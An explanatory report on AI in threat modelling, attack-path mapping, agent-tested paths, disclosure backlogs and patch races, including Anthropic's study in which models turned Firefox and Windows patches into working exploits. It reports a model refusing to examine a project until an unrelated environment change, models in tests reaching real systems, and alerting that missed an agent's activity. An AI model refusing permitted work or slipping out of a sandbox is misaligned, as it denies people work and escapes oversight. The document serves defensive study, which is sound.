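The dairy first collects configurations, code and access rights from each domain. These include the office's list of accounts and groups, the cloud account's permissions, the website's code and pipeline, the plant's firewall rules, and the rights attached to the refrigeration firm's login.

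Software then turns these records into facts, such as "this office computer holds key K", "the cloud account accepts K from any address" and "whoever has K can change prices". Ordinary programs can do this for standard formats, but a language model is more useful for scripts, comments and technicians' handover notes, which have no fixed format. If each fact includes a reference to its source file, a person can check it.

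Next, the model proposes links between domains. The office's records may describe the key only as a file called "order-sync", while the cloud's records list it under a string of random characters, so neither team can see the link from its own list. A model that reads the nightly program's code can infer that the two entries are the same key, and propose that anyone who controls the office computer can act in the cloud account. Fixed rules handle this matching badly because every company names things differently.

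An agent then tests the proposed link in a copy of the system. The copy should contain invented data, use credentials that work nowhere else and have no route to the internet, since models from several companies have reached real systems during tests. If the agent gets from the office computer into the copied cloud account, the link exists at least in the copy. If it fails, either the link does not exist or the copy differs from the live system.

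After testing, the software ranks the paths by what each one leads to and which links they share, so that the dairy can work out where to cut them. It repeats the process whenever something changes. Under the usual assumption that attackers never lose access they have gained, a new permission can create paths but can't close any, so the software only has to look for new paths that use that permission. The price change in April would take one small recalculation.

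In products and papers, "AI threat modelling" refers to systems that do very different shares of this work. In some, a model only lists threats. In others, it supplies facts or rules to a formal graph or planner, which works out the attack paths. A few have an agent try the paths.

### Models that write a list of threats

Researchers usually score such lists by precision, the share of reported items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the model reported. A tool can get perfect recall by reporting everything.

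Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, show this with an unusually small example. They tested eight small models on sorting six threats to 5G mobile networks into the six STRIDE categories. Each threat needs a yes or no for each category, which makes 36 answers, of which 14 should be yes. The best configuration gave 18 yes answers, 11 of them correct, for a precision of 61 percent and a recall of 79 percent. One of the smallest models produced usable answers for five of the threats, and 29 of those 30 answers were yes, for a precision of 45 percent and a recall of 100 percent.

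These models have 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and are far weaker than the leading ones, so the scores don't show what AI can do today. Extra training on telecommunications or security texts didn't reliably help. Some answers were unusable, for example because the explanation contradicted the label. A tool that passed them on automatically would add errors to the threat model.

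#### Known flaws as a yardstick

Testing a threat list is difficult because nobody has a complete list to compare it with. Experts disagree, describe threats at different levels of detail and overlook some. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests two tools on two practice applications with deliberately built-in flaws. ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, uses GPT-5, while Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool applies fixed STRIDE rules. Each tool received diagrams and descriptions of both applications, and an expert then judged which of the known flaws the threats it listed covered.

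| Tool and input | AzureGoat, a cloud application | VulnBank, a banking application |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, no extra documents | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, some project documents added | Not run | 54 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, more documents added | Not run | 52 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, the last two results combined | Not run | 58 of 63 |

ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws, counting its best result on each application, while Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support. ThreMoLIA also covered more of VulnBank's other 53 flaws, with 48 against 35.

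The comparison favours ThreMoLIA in a few ways. It measures only recall, so it does not penalise extra threats. Adamov and colleagues defend this by arguing that a threat can be valid even if the application does not have the flaw. That is true, but someone still has to read every threat on the list. The best VulnBank figure combines two results, while Microsoft's tool ran once. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have learnt their flaws in training. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, though a model might still recognise the design.

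More documents did not always help, and combining two results covered more flaws than either one alone. The outcome therefore depends partly on how someone words and assembles the request. Another post on the Shostack + Friends Blog warns that changes that mean nothing to a person can greatly alter a model's output, and that teams need their own tests to manage this.

#### Comparison with experts

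The tools look weaker when measured against people. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models that six AI tools had produced for two applications with biometric login against four sets of threats representing the work of novices and experts. The AI tools' threats partly resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly and were worst at finding the threats that experts had found. How the tools prompted the model mattered about as much as which model they used.

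*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested o1, o3 and Sonnet using 24 system descriptions and 745 known threats, and reached a similar conclusion. The LLMs worked quickly and found some plausible threats missing from the reference list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' threat models.

The two kinds of test probably give different results because they reward finding different kinds of threat. Practice applications contain common, well-documented mistakes that appear many times in a model's training data. An expert's most valuable contribution is often finding a threat that exists only because of how one organisation works, such as a technician who saves passwords in a maintenance file. The models in all these studies are also much weaker than the best current ones, so the gap may have narrowed since.

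A bad list of threats can be hard to recognise. Shostack judged a chatbot's answer to a showcase prompt for auditing code to be a bad threat model, "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". Fluent text also has benefits. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti contrast the bare STRIDE line that a rule-based tool prints with a model's concrete description of the same threat. They observe that most evaluations measure precision and recall, and leave open what makes a description useful to its reader.

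#### Trees from source code

Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built ThreatForest, whose agents read an application's source code, describe possible threats, expand each one into an attack tree, attach an ATT&CK technique to every step and suggest countermeasures. People can correct the results at three points in the process. ThreatForest, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application across seven sample applications.

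A panel of AI raters scored the threats, trees and countermeasures between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ATT&CK labels did much worse, with only 29 percent of 1,683 labels defensible. ThreatForest chose them with a separate, smaller program that compares the wording of each step with that of each technique. In one case, it labelled an insider's existing database permissions as a technique for running code. When Leo and colleagues asked the main model to do the whole job in a single request, 63 percent of the labels were defensible, but the result was less comprehensive.

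The weak part was therefore the text-matching program, not the language model. The countermeasures follow from the labels, so a wrong label can direct a defender towards the wrong problem. The scores also come mainly from AI raters, which may share the main model's blind spots.

ThreatForest doesn't carry out attacks, and its developers don't claim its trees are logically sound. A tree may therefore include a step that the application's settings make impossible.

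### Models that feed a graph or a planner

A formal graph can rule out such steps if its facts and rules are correct. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) tested this division of labour with MulVAL, the attack-graph tool from 2005. Three ordinary scanners supplied the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o helped write new rules for web applications in advance, and people checked the relevant ones. MulVAL then derived the paths without a language model, so each step follows from a recorded fact and a rule that a person can read.

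Stevanovic and Wachter ran the system on 54 web-security exercises whose intended flaws they knew. The median run took 24.9 seconds. The graph contained a path to the attacker's goal in every exercise, but in 24 of them no path included any of the intended kinds of flaw. On average, 83.9 percent of the paths were unrelated to the intended flaws. The researchers did not test those paths, some of which might work because an exercise can have weaknesses its designers did not intend.

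A graph can therefore show a complete route to the target and still miss the route an attacker would take. Only four of the exercises required combining two kinds of flaw, which makes them the closest to chaining. The system found both kinds in one of these exercises, one kind in two, and neither in the fourth. Errors could arise because the scanners missed evidence, the translation into facts dropped or misfiled it, or a rule was missing or too loose. The study did not measure how much each of these contributed.

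When a model draws the whole attack graph, formal rules no longer guard against its errors. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compared language models' graphs with those of human experts, and judged one by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, overly simple. That graph had four nodes and one vulnerability, and left out essential details of the exercise.

#### AURORA

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions and effects, which are the pre(s) and post(s) used earlier for links in a chain. *From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes AURORA, which combines such a planner with a language model.

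In AURORA, a language model reads the material that comes with existing attack tools and describes each tool's functions as separate actions with preconditions and effects. For example, copying the passwords stored on a machine requires administrator rights and yields credentials. The planner, an ordinary program, then links actions so that the effects of one meet the preconditions of the next. AURORA covers more than 5,500 actions from five tools, whereas an earlier automated planner covered about 30. It has built attacks modelled on 250 published reports of real intrusions and can run them automatically in a test environment.

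AURORA runs test attacks so that defenders can check whether their monitoring would catch real ones. The test attacks need connected steps, because compressing a file looks harmless alone but suspicious between collecting secret documents and sending them out of the company. Three intrusion-detection systems showed noticeably different performance on AURORA's attacks than on older test data. Experts can write more realistic test attacks, but slowly; MITRE's well-known series produced 17 attack chains in eight years.

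The planner needs a description of the test environment's operating systems, software, flaws and connections beforehand, and Wang, Li and colleagues explicitly leave out planning with incomplete information. AURORA can therefore help the dairy test whether it would notice an intruder on a path it already suspects, but it can't discover that someone left a key on an office computer.

#### BloodHound

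A defender can get many of the facts about accounts and permissions directly. BloodHound, a tool from SpecterOps, reads a Windows network's directory and records who belongs to which group, who can reset whose password and who is an administrator on which machine. It draws these relations as a graph and searches for routes from an ordinary account to control of the directory. It doesn't need a language model, and the links it reports correspond to permissions that were in the directory when BloodHound read it.

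At the retailer described earlier, BloodHound could show that the technician's account leads to the customer database. It would not show the password in the maintenance file, because the directory has no record of it. A model that reads files could find that password.

SpecterOps sells an enterprise edition of BloodHound. *Black October Made Attack Path Management a “Now” Problem* (Kohler, 2026), a post on its blog, argues that companies with too many CVEs to patch can no longer put off managing their attack paths. SpecterOps also says it has joined an OpenAI programme to bring AI capabilities to the enterprise edition. These are a vendor's claims about its own product. The argument for looking at paths is sound on other grounds, but the benefit of adding AI to BloodHound still needs to be measured independently.

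### Agents that test the path

An agent that completes an attack path in a realistic copy of the systems has shown that the links in the path exist, which no list or graph can do. Two British government teams and the internet company Cloudflare tried variants of this approach on their own systems in 2026.

#### AISI's search of its own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks looking for mistakes in the platform its researchers work on. They worked in the platform's staging environment, a separate installation for trying out changes. It had the same defences as the live platform but no real data, and their findings applied equally to both.

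For the exercise, AISI assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and would try to gain more rights, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI compared several unnamed leading models and three ways of using them.

| Method | Model's task | People's work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | Review the code for security flaws | Almost none to start, a great deal afterwards | The most reports rated high or critical, and the most false alarms |
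| Autonomous agent | Get from a researcher's access to forbidden data | Building the test beforehand | Found the five-step path described below |
| Agent with a security researcher | Propose and carry out actions | Approving each action and following the best leads | Also found the underlying mistake |

Reading source code took the most human time, although it had looked like the method that would need the fewest resources. Many of the problems the model found were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were the engineers' deliberate compromises, and others had a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked. AISI sometimes used a second model to filter the reports, but only AISI's most experienced engineers could identify the important ones.

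The most interesting finding was a mistake in how the platform isolated its users from one another. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in AI charges, and the whole project cost less than £1,000, excluding staff time.

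The exercise also tested the platform's monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities. A threat model that assumed that defenders would notice the agent would have been right only with the more advanced system.

AISI did not publish counts of true and false reports, so readers can't calculate the agent's precision. They can't calculate its recall either, because nobody has a complete list of the platform's mistakes. But the five-step path is good evidence that an agent can find a real route that capable engineers had overlooked in their own system.

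#### Nine government organisations

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports a larger but shallower exercise. The centre, a partnership between the NCSC and a government department, held weekly sessions for a month in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to examine code the government had already published. Each team could build its own tools.

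One team's method resembles the process outlined for the dairy. Ordinary scanners produced a ranked list of findings, which a model used as leads while reading the code. Separate agents then tried to combine findings into attack paths, one agent per path, and a final stage checked whether each path was viable. Another team set six agents to challenge one another's conclusions in turn. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's severity after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. AISI's source-code reviews had missed this kind of context. A person still checked every line before passing a finding on.

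The teams reported 407 findings for £13,000 in AI charges, or about £32 each, excluding people's time. The total includes weaknesses the organisations already knew about and had contained by other means. One critical weakness would have let an outsider bypass the checks on unknown contributors and get into the automated pipeline of a repository behind an important digital service. From there the outsider might have obtained credentials and altered the code. The teams had fixed all the critical weaknesses by the time of the report and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

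The centre concluded that how the work was organised mattered more than which model was used, and that many leading and near-leading models scan code about equally well. It also found that models could trace weaknesses across the boundaries between services, which traditional scanners can't do. However, because the code was public, the agents saw no private configurations and few access rights, where many cross-domain links lie. The centre plans to include private code in its next phase.

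#### Cloudflare's fifty repositories

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that just asking a coding agent to look for flaws worked badly. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a hundred thousand lines of code usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what an attacker could reach before the agent's context window fills up.

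Cloudflare instead built a harness that divides the work among many agents. One group reads a repository and describes its entry points and trust boundaries. Then about fifty agents run at a time, each searching one place for one kind of flaw, and they can run code to test whether a suspected flaw is real. An independent agent tries to disprove each finding and is not allowed to report new ones. Other stages merge duplicates and send thinly covered areas back to be searched again.

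Cloudflare considers tracing the most important stage. When the agents confirm a flaw in a shared library, a separate new agent checks each repository that uses the library to see whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw there. FIRST's scoring guidance leaves this question to each user of a library, and few users have time to answer it. Tracing also crosses team boundaries, since the library's maintainers rarely know how every other team uses it. Each reachable flaw becomes the starting point for a new search.

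Using the same harness, other leading models found a fair number of the same flaws but tended to stop after describing them, whereas Mythos Preview combined minor flaws into one working demonstration. This is consistent with the government centre's finding that models are about equal, which concerned scanning code. As in the exploit tests, a good harness does much to make up for a weaker model in finding flaws, but less in combining them.

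False alarms remained a problem because models asked to find flaws will report some whether or not any exist, usually hedged with words such as "potentially". Cloudflare saw more false alarms in projects written in C and C++, languages that leave the programmer to manage memory. Mythos Preview's reports took less time to judge, mainly because a working demonstration shows that a flaw is real. Cloudflare's account is better evidence of how to organise such a search than of how much the search finds, because the company published no totals and sells products based on the kind of defence it recommends.

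The model also sometimes refused to help, even though Cloudflare's version lacked the usual added safeguards. It declined to examine one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. Unrecorded refusals are dangerous in threat modelling because an unexamined part of the system looks the same as a part without flaws.

### How the map can fail

If 90 percent of the links a model proposes are real and errors are independent, a path of five proposed links has about a 59 percent chance of being real (0.9⁵). Defenders who trust untested paths could spend weeks on routes that don't exist, or cut a connection that staff need. Testing each link in a copy of the network removes most of these errors. But a failed test doesn't prove that a link is false, because the copy may lack a saved password that makes the path work in the live network, so the map should mark the link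 "not reproduced" instead of deleting it.

Testing the proposed links does not reveal the ones that were missed. ThreMoLIA's best result covered about 93 percent of the known flaws. If a process found each link with that probability, again independently, it would find all five links of a path like AISI's only about 69 percent of the time. At the 54 percent average coverage that Stevanovic and Wachter measured, it would do so about 4 percent of the time. These coverage figures come from different tasks, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly small omissions add up on long paths. A missing link is also more dangerous than an invented one because it can make a network look safe.

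A company can estimate what its own process misses the way Adamov and colleagues tested theirs. Someone outside the search plants a few known weaknesses in the copy, including some that cross domains, and counts how many the process finds. This is a practical way to answer Shostack's last question, whether the team did a good job. The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted weaknesses are easier to find than the real ones.

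#### Incomplete records and silent suppliers

Some links are missing because the records don't contain them. The collector reads only the systems that someone has configured it to read, so it misses a forgotten test server or an account that a former employee set up privately. Comparing independent records helps find these gaps. For example, the firewall may have logged traffic from a machine that isn't in the inventory.

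Suppliers are a harder case because they may refuse to share their records. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) extends MulVAL to follow software from the machines that assemble it to the machines that run it. The calculation took 53 seconds for 3,000 machines with 39,000 pieces of software, and 48 minutes for 6,000 machines with 186,000. But someone has to declare how each product is put together, which the makers of closed-source products may not do. Without that information, a defender has to use the original MulVAL, which produces a less accurate graph.

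The dairy can still model what it can't see by assuming that an intruder already controls the refrigeration firm. It can then start the attack path at the firm's login to the plant. AISI's exercise similarly gave the attacker a researcher's access and didn't cover how the attacker had obtained it. The resulting map shows what the dairy would lose from a break-in at the supplier, but not how likely one is.

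#### If someone steals the map

A finished map contains information that an intruder normally has to gather step by step on the live network, risking detection. Intruders already run BloodHound to map attack paths inside networks they have entered. A stolen map with tested paths would be worse, because they would also learn which routes work.

Making the map also creates a new risk. A system that logs in to the office, the cloud and the plant to collect records has credentials for all three, so anyone who takes it over gains a new path between these domains. The dairy can avoid this by having each domain export its records to the mapping system, which then needs no login to any of them. The exports should leave out passwords and keys, since the map only has to show that a key exists and what it opens.

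Companies that use a hosted model also send their code and configurations to its provider. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre limited this exposure by starting with code that was already public. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* advises organisations to limit what the AI can do and access, so that it doesn't leak information or disrupt their systems. Limiting access conflicts with cross-domain mapping, which depends on seeing several domains at once. One compromise is to have a separate agent examine each domain in detail and pass on only the facts about keys, logins and connections that lead out of it. The combined map would show the crossings between domains without giving anyone who steals it every detail of each network, but it would miss any crossing that an agent failed to recognise.

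## Patching before an attack

A map of attack paths improves security only if someone changes a system because of it. Pre-emptive patching means repairing a weakness because it lies on a predicted attack path, before any known attack has used it. For example, the invented company might add a login to its help tool because the tool lies on a path to the customer records.

Most patching is either routine or a response to an attack or signs of one. In routine patching, a company installs its suppliers' updates, usually on a fixed schedule and without considering where each flaw lies in its own network. In an emergency repair, staff must also look for intruders already inside the network. Instead of patching, a company can block the attack path by removing an access right, closing a connection or switching off a feature.

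A company can't patch a flaw that nobody has found, but it can still block a predicted path that depends on one. Once the dairy has modelled an intruder at its refrigeration firm, it can keep the firm's login switched off except when it has called an engineer, even though it knows of no flaw there. It can also decide where to search for flaws first. If a single flaw in one part of the ordering website would expose every customer's details, the dairy can have agents examine that part before the rest, then patch what they find.

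Software makers face the same problem on a larger scale. Silvanovich (2026) works for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. In *Policy and Disclosure*, she advises software makers to plan for a serious flaw becoming public at short notice, and to consider measures other than a patch, because attackers may find the flaw first. She reports that some makers are experimenting with temporarily disabling the faulty part of a program.

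### From discovery to installation

Repairing a flaw takes six stages. Someone finds the flaw, someone else confirms it is real, and the finder reports it to the maker. The maker then writes a fix and releases it, and customers install the release. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) counts flaws at the earlier stages, and *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives delays for the last two.

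| Stage | Recent figures |
|---|---|
| Finding | Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year |
| Confirming | Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026 |
| Reporting | Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 flaws |
| Fixing | Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087; Project Zero allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw |
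| Releasing | A median of 19 days for 18 Firefox fixes; up to five weeks for a Windows fix that waits for the monthly release |
| Installing | Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes 7 days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's devices, and forces a restart on day 11 |

The counts show where flaws accumulate but not how long each one takes to repair. The last two rows describe organisations that repair flaws quickly, but Xiao and colleagues note that companies typically take many weeks or months.

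People who find flaws press makers to fix them by setting a date on which they will publish the details. Since 2021, Project Zero had allowed 90 days for the fix and another 30 for users to install it. It dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026, and will cut the limit to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster change. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the limit will be 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. Both organisations argue that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so three months of secrecy protects users less than it used to.

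A short deadline can also do harm. The researcher in the Fernfile example reported the flaw in February, and the company released its fix in April. Under a 30-day limit, she would have published in March, before the law firms had a fix to install. Software makers raised this danger with Project Zero. They also warned that they might put its reports ahead of more severe flaws from other finders, and that a maker who couldn't meet the deadline might not try. Because of these concerns, Project Zero is lowering the limit gradually. Anthropic will agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

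### Project Glasswing's repairs

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also scans open-source software, and publishes running totals only for those scans. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the early figures.

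| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6 percent | 12 percent |

Maintainers are the people who look after an open-source project, often as volunteers. The number of fixes they have released has grown faster than the number of reports, but it started very low, and the number of reported flaws without a fix has tripled to nearly 4,500. The dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September, and maintainers released nearly four more a day over the next eight weeks. At that pace, the backlog would take more than three years to clear, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because maintainers will decide that some of these flaws don't need a fix.

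Many more flaws haven't reached a maintainer. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 37,966 candidates include every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside firms confirmed 6,009 (94.2 percent) of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, but only 1,862 flaws had gone to maintainers after this review. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, without the same review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck. The company had said in May that the later stages, designing and deploying patches, were also short of people.

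#### Disputes over the numbers

After the May report, Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders needed to judge its claims. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in November, 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates.

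VulnCheck took its number from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual flaws, not from the dashboard's total of 629. The two sources already differed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger and the dashboard showed 421. The exact number is uncertain, but on either count most of the reported flaws remain unrepaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard, found part of it justified and part based on a misreading. It also notes that the totals leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, and these repairs could easily outnumber the public ones.

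The 94.2 percent confirmation rate includes real flaws that someone had already reported and others that the maintainer won't fix. Results look much worse without outside review. OSS Scanner, a free service from Anthropic, sends findings straight to the projects that sign up for it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports weren't vulnerabilities and had confirmed six, all of low severity. They hadn't yet assessed the other nine.

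Waiting is also risky, because if honest researchers are independently finding the same flaws as Anthropic, attackers can too. More than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries are now marked as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. The label alone doesn't show who found a flaw first, but Garrity had already found 18 cases in which a project patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

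Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck uses this low number to question whether the flaws are useful to attackers. Successful early patching would also keep the number low, so distinguishing the two explanations would require a comparison with similar flaws that nobody patched early.

### The autumn surge

Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. On 13 October 2026 it released more than 1,400, after nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times the usual number (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, counted 1,413, and gHale (2026), in *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,415. The October release had more fixes than all of 2020,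 the previous record year, when Microsoft patched 1,261 flaws. Microsoft's total for 2026 had passed 4,000 with two months left. Kohler, using the name "Black October", argues that companies now have too many flaws to patch.

Microsoft credits language models with finding so many flaws. Attackers were known to be exploiting only one of the October flaws, a bypass of a Windows security feature, so Microsoft fixed the rest before any known attack. By the definition above, though, this was early repair rather than pre-emptive patching, because Microsoft fixed the flaws its searches had found and couldn't know which ones lay on an attack path at the dairy or the retailer.

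The surge moved much of the remaining work to customers. Security teams often test updates before installing them, in case a fix stops other software from working, and their systems stay vulnerable in the meantime. If a team spent ten minutes on each of the 1,413 fixes, it would need about 235 hours, or nearly six working weeks for one person, and the next release would arrive after four weeks. Few companies use every affected product, and Microsoft bundles many fixes together, so the real burden is smaller, but it still grows with each release.

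### How a patch can start a race

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, as exploit_agent did with web applications. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and when a user installs it. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit.

Suppose a company installs a patch i days after its release, and attackers have a working exploit e days after the release. The company is exposed to that exploit for

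max(0, i − e) days.

The WannaCry attack in 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. A company that installed the patch on day 11 was protected well before the attack. If the exploit had been ready on day 1, that company would have been exposed for ten days. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days. Many update schedules still depend on delays of that length.

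#### Anthropic's n-day study

Xiao and colleagues measured how far language models have shortened the delay. They first took 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and gave each model the changed source code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and test versions of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and didn't see the original bug reports. They had three trials per flaw, with three million tokens for each.

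The first task was to crash the old version of the engine but not the repaired one, which shows that the model has found the right flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches. It produced the first crash in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. It then turned eight of the 14 into working exploits in roughly 12 hours. A working exploit had to read a secret file that JavaScript code can't normally reach, and to do so only on the old version.

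Claude Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. To measure consistency, the study ran the three best models 50 times on every patch. Mythos Preview produced the crash in all 50 runs for seven of the flaws, while the other two models did so for only one flaw each.

The test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, so an attacker would still have needed a way out of the browser's sandbox. But attackers can start work before a patch is officially out, because Mozilla develops Firefox in public and its fixes appear in the source code before users receive them. Mythos Preview needed less than an hour for its first exploit, and the version of Firefox with that fix came out 18 days after the fix became visible. In the formula, e is then about −18, and a user who installed the update on release day would already have been exposed for 18 days. Mozilla has since moved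 its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

The second part of the study used 21 patches for the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models worked from the compiled programs, automatic reconstructions of their code and Microsoft's short public descriptions. All the flaws postdated the models' training data.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
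|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by the next-best model | 2 | 0 |
| What success gave the attacker | Control of the engine | Complete control of the machine, from an ordinary account |

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in AI charges, or about $2,000 each. Anthropic calls them full chains because each one combines several abilities, such as reading and then overwriting the kernel's memory, to get past Windows' defences. The testers checked that every exploit started from the assigned flaw, so a chain doesn't necessarily contain several vulnerabilities that could be fixed separately. Opus 4.8 came close in several trials, obtaining the individual abilities but failing to combine them.

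Microsoft publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and had rated 14 of the 21 "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and took full control of the machine through one rated "unlikely". A company that had used the ratings to decide which patches could wait would have relied on estimates of what human attackers could do.

Besides writing an exploit, an attacker must find vulnerable machines and avoid detection. To exploit these Windows flaws, the attacker must already have an ordinary account on the machine. Exploits written quickly may not work, and most of those that followed October's PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, didn't. Defenders can't count on that, because many attackers can use a single working exploit.

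### Patches that AI writes

If models can write exploits in hours, defenders would like them to write patches as quickly. It is easy to test whether a patch blocks the input that triggered the flaw. But a careless patch may block only that input and leave the underlying mistake in place, so that a slightly different input still works. It may also fix the flaw but break a function that users need. A good check therefore also tries variations of the attack and runs the program's ordinary tests.

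DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for such systems. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. They found 54 of the inserted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43 without human help. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't inserted. The organisers checked that patches stopped the attack without breaking the program, so the results are better evidence that the patches were correct than a simple count would be.

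CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, works on ordinary open-source projects. In its first six months, it produced 72 fixes that Google submitted to the projects after human researchers reviewed each one. CodeMender can also rewrite code so that a whole type of memory error can no longer do harm. Xiao and colleagues recommend the same approach, using programming languages that prevent memory errors and defences that block entire classes of exploit. This comes closest to patching an unknown flaw, because nobody has to find the particular mistake first.

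These results are more than a year old, and AI-written repair has since become part of normal work at some software makers. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses AI models to find, sort and patch hundreds of security bugs. Anthropic says it includes a patch or a workaround with its reports where it can, but only about one in eight of the flaws it has reported has a fix. A suggested patch saves the maintainer from writing one, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether it is right, release it and deal with the consequences. Many of the projects on Anthropic's list don't have a paid team to do this, as Chrome does.

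### Choosing what to repair first

With thousands of fixes waiting, the order matters a great deal. The three main ways of ranking them fail in different places.

| Ranking | What comes first | Repair before the first attack? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Flaws with the highest scores | Yes | Minor flaws that form a chain |
| Known exploitation | Flaws that attackers have already used | No, except for later victims | Flaws that attackers haven't used yet |
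| Attack path | Weaknesses on routes to valuable targets | Yes | Links missing from the map |

Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Krebs quotes, advises companies to start with the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. By mid-October, Microsoft had patched more than 4,000 flaws that year, of which only 26 had entered the KEV catalogue. A small team can fix 26 flaws, so the advice is sound for the first day's work. But it doesn't protect the first victim of a flaw, and faster exploits leave everyone else less time to learn from that attack.

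Selecting flaws by severity leaves a longer list, with about 80 critical flaws in the October release alone, and the ratings depend on who makes them. Garrity looked at the Anthropic findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Silvanovich makes the more basic objection that severity affects how much a flaw harms users, but not how likely attackers are to find it. Her team therefore ignores severity when it sets deadlines.

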